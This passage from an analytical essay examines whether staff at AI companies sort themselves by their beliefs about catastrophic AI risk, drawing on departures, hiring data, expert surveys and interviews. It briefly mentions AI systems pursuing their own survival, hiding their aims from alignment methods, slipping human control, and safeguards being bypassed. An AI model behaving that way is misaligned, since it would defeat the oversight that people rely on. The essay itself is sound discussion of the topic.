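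| Worried people leave the calm company | Equally worried at both | More worried than those who stay | Calmer as a group at the calm company, though no individual has changed |
| Colleagues persuade each other | Equally worried at both | About as worried as colleagues who joined when they did | Have moved towards their company's usual view |
| Staff feel less free to speak at the calm company | Equally worried in private | Speak out once they have left | Equally worried in anonymous surveys |

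The views of long-serving staff are the hardest to interpret. If veterans at a relatively unworried company worry less about catastrophic risk than its new recruits do, the more worried employees may have left, or colleagues may have persuaded them to worry less. Researchers could tell which only by surveying the same people repeatedly.

New hires provide cleaner evidence because their colleagues haven't had time to influence them, but they already have opinions when they arrive. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. A company that hired at random from this field would therefore start with fairly worried staff.

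### The seven who left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders already held their views on safety when they started the company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that seven people moved together from OpenAI in early 2021. She said they wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Many of them had worked together before, at OpenAI or at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The seven can't have got their concern about safety from working at Anthropic, although they may well have persuaded each other in those earlier jobs.

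In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei named two beliefs that the group held more strongly than most people at OpenAI. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers also had to work on alignment. Together, these beliefs are a reason to worry, because they imply that very powerful AI is coming and will not be safe by default.

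But the founders did not sound especially frightened. In the 2022 interview, Dario called the argument that AI could threaten humanity "at least potentially legitimate", and wasn't sure there was much value in talking about it a lot at that point. The group left OpenAI over how to do the research, and did not say they also disagreed with their colleagues about the probability of extinction.

Amodei later put more emphasis on trust. He told an interviewer that he left because he had lost faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. NDTV reports that he doubted OpenAI's commitment to doing AI "the right way". In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). By then the two companies were fierce competitors, which gave him a reason to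 describe the split unflatteringly. Still, his explanations are compatible, because a leader's insincerity about safety matters much more to an employee who thinks the product is dangerous.

Anthropic's founding also limits whom it can attract. Its recruits have to be willing to build frontier models, so people who think nobody should build them will mostly work elsewhere. Anthropic's staff can therefore be more worried than OpenAI's and still less worried than people who refuse to work for either.

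### Leike, Schulman and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Fortune, 2024). He joined Anthropic that month to "continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, notes that Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one.

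Leike may have left OpenAI partly to get computing power. Quartz reports that the company repeatedly turned down his team's requests for chips, and a researcher who can't run his experiments might leave however worried he is about AI. But Leike wanted the chips for a problem he considered urgent, so it is hard to tell how much of his frustration came from fear about AI. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. OpenAI, too, once attracted worried people, and a company can lose that appeal within a few years.

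John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic, in August 2024, but gave different reasons. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, return to hands-on technical work and do research with people "deeply engaged" in the topics that interested him most. He denied that he was leaving for lack of support, and said OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. If that is true, he was drawn to Anthropic rather than driven out of OpenAI, though he may have been speaking politely of a company he had helped to found. He left Anthropic after about five months for a start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, found no clear reason for his departure.

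Other safety staff left OpenAI besides Leike and Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

That is far more than ordinary turnover. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 67% of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but Kokotajlo's group lost about 14 in roughly that time.

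Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and his count was informal, but the OpenAI statement that Goldman quotes does not dispute it. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it. If he was right, worried people were leaving OpenAI in unusual numbers. We can't tell how much calmer the remaining staff were without also knowing the views of the 16 who stayed and of anyone OpenAI hired afterwards.

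Some departures were involuntary. OpenAI reportedly fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). A dismissal changes the average view within a company just as a resignation does. Miles Brundage also left that October, and said that OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and distributing its staff among other teams (Fortune, 2024). A reorganisation like this can make the safety staff look smaller or less worried even though the same people, with the same views, still work at the company.

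Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. He thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If so, OpenAI's safety researchers sounded calmer in 2024 than they were. People who left might have sounded calmer too, because OpenAI's old exit agreement barred them from criticising the company. Pressure to stay quiet is a weaker explanation for the gap in 2026, because OpenAI endorsed the July letter and signers could withhold their names.

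### What the hiring figures can show

A few well-known researchers may not be typical of employees as a whole. SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to track engineers in general, and reported in May 2025 that they were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

These ratios are weaker evidence of Anthropic's appeal than they look, because SignalFire did not publish the number of moves behind them, and a young, fast-growing company would gain engineers from an older one even if nobody cared about safety.

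Suppose an old company has 3,000 engineers and a new one has 1,000. A tenth of the engineers at each leave every year and pick their next job at random from all the vacancies in the industry. The new company has 900 vacancies and the old one has 300. Then

moves to the new company ÷ moves back = (300 × 900) ÷ (100 × 300) = 9.

The ratio is 9 to 1 even though every engineer in the example chose at random. It is unclear from SignalFire's wording whether it had already adjusted for the companies' different sizes. If it had, the same example would give a ratio of only 3 to 1, and growth would explain less of the real figures.

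In explaining the moves, SignalFire called Anthropic "the hot new startup" and DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team "ripe for movement". It also mentioned the freedom Anthropic gives its researchers, its flexible working arrangements and Claude's popularity among developers. None of these explanations involves fear of AI. An engineer could make the same move out of fear of extinction or to work on an admired product with clever colleagues.

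Pay could have the same effect. Lazzaro mentions packages of up to $10 million for experienced researchers, though she argues that a company's safety record was starting to matter too. Rivals also used strict noncompete agreements to keep people, according to Fortune (2025), so staff movement partly reflects who was legally free to leave.

There is some evidence that salary alone doesn't determine where staff work. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that Anthropic kept more of its staff than its rivals did, although Amodei was unwilling to match the enormous salaries Zuckerberg offered. But employees also own shares, so someone who turned down a higher salary to stay at Anthropic may still have made an excellent financial decision. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* put the company's value at $170 billion, and it went public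 in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, nearly nine times as much.

Retention doesn't follow the companies' public views of risk very closely either. Over two years, Anthropic kept 80% of its hires, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic, though Hassabis won't say how likely a catastrophe is. In a separate comparison of engineering teams, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retention, which suggests that a company like Netflix can keep its engineers without a mission to prevent human extinction.

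Anthropic's appeal also extends beyond researchers. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs there accepted, compared with 95% of those offered jobs in sales and similar work. If concern about AI were the main attraction, we would probably expect technical candidates to accept more often than the others. But their rate may be lower just because they had more rival offers.

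Later figures narrow Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. According to OODA Loop, SignalFire found that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. These ratios measure growth and don't show where the engineers came from or went. SignalFire's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no ratios for moves between particular companies.

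The evidence that staff choose companies by belief is therefore fairly good for a few dozen safety researchers, some of whom explained their reasons, but weak for the thousands of engineers and other staff who joined later. Comparing the pay that candidates accept could provide a better test. If candidates who worry about catastrophic risk will work for less at Anthropic than at its rivals, and unworried candidates won't, then belief is affecting where people work.

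### How averages change when nobody changes their mind

Even modest sorting can have a large effect on the companies' average estimates of risk. In an invented example, companies A, B and C employ 300 safety staff in total, who all answer the same question about the probability of catastrophe. Then 40 people from B, whose answers average 20%, move to A.

| Company | Before the move | After the move |
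|---|---|---|
| A | 60 people averaging 25% | 100 people averaging 23% |
| B | 120 people averaging 10% | 80 people averaging 5% |
| C | 120 people averaging 5% | 120 people averaging 5% |
| All three | 300 people averaging 11% | 300 people averaging 11% |

The average falls at both A and B because the 40 people are less worried than A's existing staff but much more worried than the colleagues they leave behind. Someone who surveyed both companies before and after the move might conclude that staff at each had become less worried, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The gap between A and B also grows, from 15 percentage points to 18.

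B was divided before, with 40 people averaging 20% and 80 averaging 5%. Afterwards its average is the same as C's, and an outsider might think its staff had always seen little danger.

The pooled average, which counts each person equally, stays at 11%, so it doesn't show the move. Averaging the three company figures without weighting them by size gives a drop from about 13.3% to 11%, which wrongly suggests that the industry has become calmer.

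The pooled average can help distinguish sorting from persuasion, however. Suppose nobody moves, but B's other staff persuade those 40 people to lower their estimates from 20% to 5%. B's average falls to 5%, just as it did when people moved, but the pooled average now falls too, from 11% to 9%.

When people leave the industry, they change the average only at the company they left. If the 40 go to universities or nonprofits instead of A, the remaining 260 average about 9.6%, and again nobody has changed their mind. Some real departures were of this kind, such as Josh Engels's move from Google DeepMind to METR. Departures can also raise the average. When LeCun left Meta, its research staff became a little more worried on average because he was no longer one of them.

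Staff also move in ways that put people with different beliefs in the same company. Zhao took his concerns from OpenAI to Meta, whose leader is the least sympathetic of the five to a slowdown. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of its reputation on safety, and then left Anthropic too.

### Exposure as a rival explanation

People may also become worried because of what they learn at work. Someone who joins Anthropic with no opinion about AI risk will hear colleagues discuss it, read their research and perhaps find the arguments convincing. At a company where few people discuss it, the same person might never give it much thought. Employees' views at the two companies would then differ even if both had hired identical people.

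Kokotajlo described the same process in the opposite direction. He told Goldman that majority opinion and people's incentives shape what a company considers "a reasonable view", so it didn't surprise him that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race. Departures can reinforce this, because when worried people leave, those who remain hear fewer of their arguments.

A survey of 111 AI experts gives some support to the idea that exposure to AI safety ideas affects experts' views about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked them how well they knew several of these ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of a system to pursue certain subgoals, such as its own survival, whatever its final goal is. The survey found that 63% of the experts had never heard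 of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least concerned. Another idea on the list was scalable oversight, or ways to evaluate and control AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

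Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but the link between familiarity and scepticism is weaker than his summary suggests. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, perhaps because 77% agreed that they should.

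It is also uncertain whether familiarity leads to worry, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study, so the results are weak evidence about the safety teams at the five companies.

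Field also tested persuasion more directly in a small experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three, including an extract from Aschenbrenner, warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not discuss extinction. People who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

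This result is only weak evidence against exposure as an explanation. The readings took less than five minutes, and someone unmoved by a single article could easily change their mind after two years of working next to people like Hubinger. Also, only 87 people reached the questions that followed, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment would detect only a large effect.

Anthropic could investigate this by surveying staff who probably didn't join because of their views on AI. SignalFire's 2026 report found that the leading AI companies now have a larger share of their staff in recruitment, finance and law than the big technology companies do. If Anthropic asked its new accountants about catastrophic risk in their first week and again a year later, a clear rise in concern would be hard to attribute to sorting, especially if accountants who started at OpenAI at the same time showed no such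 rise.

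## Whether safety teams form one optimistic group

The claim that safety staff form one optimistic group could be true even if the companies' engineers and accountants have sorted themselves by belief. No prominent critic seems to have argued for it in full. Outsiders sometimes make nearly the opposite generalisation, that the whole industry predicts doom. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, for instance, Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

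Who takes and keeps these jobs still gives decent support to the single-bloc claim. A researcher who is sure that AI will kill everyone whatever the companies do has little reason to apply. Someone who thinks the companies make the danger worse will probably look for work at a university or a nonprofit. Some of those who join later give up, such as Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Those who remain are well paid, often own shares and work among people who made the same choice. We might therefore expect them to be more hopeful than safety researchers elsewhere. Since this happens at every company, we might also expect the companies' safety teams to be similar.

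Company safety teams form one optimistic group only if they are more optimistic than safety researchers who work elsewhere, and differ from each other much less than they differ from those researchers. Suppose outside researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% on average, and the safety teams at three companies average 14%, 15% and 16%. Calling the teams one optimistic group would then be accurate. But if the teams averaged 5%, 15% and 25%, that description would be misleading. Their overall average would still be 15%, but the most worried team would be closer to the outside researchers than to the least worried team.

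### Three meanings of "optimistic"

An optimistic safety researcher might believe that disaster is unlikely, that alignment is solvable, or that working inside a company helps. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

Whether someone believes disaster is unlikely depends on what they count as a disaster. In a podcast episode written up by Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a man who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. He thought the AIs deserved the future more. Sun doesn't think this view is common at AI companies, but anyone who holds it could expect humanity to lose control and still give a low p(doom).

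Some researchers also expect AI to be good for humanity while thinking it could pose a major risk. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Those shares add up to about 112%, so at least 12% of the researchers must have given both answers.

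A researcher could be confident that fifty years of work would solve alignment but doubt it will be solved in time, because they expect superintelligence in five years. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

That is less gloomy than it sounds, because only one approach has to work. If there were four, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The approaches probably aren't independent, though, since a model good enough at hiding its aims might defeat all of them. Patel writes that the remaining hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves during recursive self-improvement, which I doubt most people would call optimism.

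Someone can also be very worried and still think working inside a company helps. Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. He added that the companies would not stop building these systems just because he left.

Even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction could justify staying at an AI company. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 12% if she stays and 12.001% if she leaves. In a population of eight billion, that difference amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so she has a strong reason to stay. If she thought her work sped up AI and raised the risk by the same amount, she would have an equally strong reason to leave, even if she put the overall risk at only 1%.

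The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody can measure one researcher's effect on the risk, and researchers' salaries give them a reason to overestimate the good they do. Even if the companies would carry on without Nanda, it doesn't follow that his staying helps. Jeffrey Ladish had similar worries but drew a different conclusion. SMARTmania reports that he left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

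The argument about who takes these jobs falls well short of showing that safety teams form one optimistic group. There is good reason to expect safety staff to believe that working inside helps, since many people who disagree will have gone elsewhere, but most nurses and teachers presumably think their work helps too. The argument gives little reason to expect safety staff to think disaster is unlikely, because someone who thinks AI is almost harmless is less likely to make a career of preventing it from killing everyone.

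### Comparing company staff with safety researchers elsewhere

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026, before that year's summit, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

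Nanda's "at least 10%" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" don't necessarily show that they are more optimistic than the survey's median of 25%. Both men gave a minimum, which is compatible with a best guess of 30%. They were also talking only about extinction, whereas the survey included permanent disempowerment. One attendee put extinction alone below 10%, lower than Nanda did, but saw a significant chance of disempowerment and so could still have given the survey a high figure.

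Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and the survey question covers about 74. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%,

more than twice the survey's median. If nearly all the danger came from superintelligence arriving within the next ten years, the chance by 2100 would be only slightly above 10%. Hubinger's statement is compatible with both, so we can't tell whether he is more or less worried than the typical attendee.

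Even if an insider had answered the same question, one answer would be little evidence of what a whole team thinks. About a quarter of the attendees gave 14% or less, but one such answer wouldn't show that leaders in AI safety are optimists as a group.

The survey also isn't a fair sample of safety researchers outside the companies. People who attend a summit on existential risk have usually decided that the risk is serious, and critics complained that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike. The organisers didn't publish the answers by employer, so readers can't tell whether any of the 59 work at the companies.

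Nanda and Hubinger look less optimistic beside AI researchers in general. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. SMARTmania reports that the mean was 18%, that 1,489 people answered this question, and that about a tenth of those contacted responded to the survey. An estimate of more than 10% for extinction alone is above that median, though it could still be below the mean. Whether company safety staff seem optimistic therefore depends heavily on whom we compare them with, and nobody has asked them and safety researchers elsewhere the same question.

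Estimates from people who have left are some evidence that company staff are less worried. Irving's 50% and Turner's one in three are well above the minimums that Nanda and Hubinger gave while still employed. But four people are too few to show whether the most worried staff leave or people give their real estimates only after leaving.

Safety researchers outside the companies are also divided on how pessimistic to be about alignment. Some of the summit's attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that researchers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected human-level AI after 2032. They wanted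 more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

### What the Palisade and BBC interviews can show

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates AI hacking and whether people can control the most capable models, has filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 and published 12 by about 1 October 2026. SMARTmania notes, and Palisade acknowledges, that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety staff were over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, which may have put some sceptics off taking part.

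The published interviews are particularly uninformative about Anthropic. The only interviewee who had worked there was Ladish, now Palisade's executive director. He helped build Anthropic's information security programme, so he knows the company, but he can't speak for its alignment researchers. None of the 12 interviewees represented Meta or xAI.

The interviews show that not everyone on these safety teams is relaxed about the danger. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". He thought it was "anybody's guess" whether we would cure cancer, lose every job or be "maybe all dead", according to The Jerusalem Post. Another OpenAI researcher, Jason Wolfe, wrote elsewhere that humanity would be "quite lucky" to stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar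 Bill for AI Pause*.

But 12 interviews can't show how much the companies differ, and even a random sample of that size would be too small. Suppose Palisade had picked four safety researchers at random from each of three companies, and their estimates varied as much as those of the summit's attendees, whose standard deviation was about 24 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two companies' averages would be

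√(24²/4 + 24²/4) ≈ 17 percentage points,

so a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. Palisade would need roughly 90 people from each company to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. Some safety teams are smaller than that (xAI's had two or three people for most of 2025), so it would be better to ask everyone on them.

Palisade's participants were mostly worried, but in September 2026 the BBC reported that several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind doubted that AI would cause mass death. Mesazhi, an Albanian-language site that summarised the BBC's report, says that some of them responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated, because he gave too little detail and evidence. Coxon had suggested that AI agents might make and use biological weapons,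 but hadn't explained how.

The demand for detail is reasonable, and a plausible sequence of events would strengthen Coxon's case. Fraser, the data scientist at Meta, objected instead that there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a good reply to anyone who says we are certain to die, but a weaker one to Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at slightly over 10%.

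The BBC also spoke to Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in 2026. He said that people were joking partly because the warnings were so old, and that employees of AI companies hadn't suddenly decided the previous week that AI would kill everyone. He stressed that experts had more nuanced views, and pointed to concrete dangers such as hackers getting around a model's safeguards. These remarks don't show whether Jain thinks extinction is unlikely.

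None of the sceptics Mesazhi describes was clearly on a company's safety staff at the time, so the BBC's report is weak evidence about safety teams. It is better evidence that views differ within companies. OpenAI, for example, has employed both Ceron Uribe and someone who found Coxon's fears exaggerated. If views vary as much within safety teams, giving each company a single label would repeat much of the mistake of giving the whole industry one.

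### Why no survey settles the matter

No survey seems to have asked all the safety teams the same question and published the answers by company, which is what it would take to find out how much they differ. News sites reported a Cybernews survey of 103 published researchers in November 2026, but Playtech gives the results for all of them together. It reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Even if Cybernews had sorted the answers by employer, the sample would probably include very few people from any one safety team.

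A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for employees in AI, comes closer in one respect, because staff at all five companies can take part. But they don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises, "We do not compare or rank companies." It explains that respondents therefore can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This is a sensible way to get honest answers, but it prevents the comparison that would test whether safety teams form a single bloc. The survey also asks about obstacles to raising concerns, not the probability of catastrophe.

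### When one label is still useful

Safety staff have more in common in the pressures they face than in their beliefs. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that Coxon told the BBC people at these companies were serious about wanting regulation because they "find themselves trapped in a race". A safety researcher who asks for another month of testing is asking the company to lose a month to its rivals, whether she puts the risk at 1% or 50%. The Jerusalem Post reports that Palisade's participants said AI companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution.

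A critic could therefore drop the word "optimistic" and keep much of the argument. All five companies have something to gain from moving quickly, so outsiders shouldn't rely on any of their safety teams to stop a dangerous project, however worried the staff are. This is also a reason to want evaluators who don't depend on the company they are checking. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. When the BBC asked Anthropic and OpenAI when their promised outside evaluators would start, neither gave a specific date.

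Anthropic's lobbying illustrates how little staff concern may reveal about what a company does. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally, take it to a single federal court in Washington and establish an imminent risk. Any order would expire after 45 days. The law would also prevent states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents.

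Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, and Anthropic might have honest reasons for preferring one national law to a different law in every state. But someone who knew only Hubinger's estimate would probably have expected Anthropic to propose a law that made stopping easier, and would have predicted less accurately than someone who knew only that Anthropic was competing to build AI.

Safety staff at every company also have some power because their employers need them. Wiblin thinks the companies fear that employees will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. If he is right, managers have more reason to listen where more of the staff care about catastrophic risk. Hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter, so its managers have to consider how many might object or leave. xAI's managers have much less reason to worry,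 unless their staff are more concerned than they have said in public.
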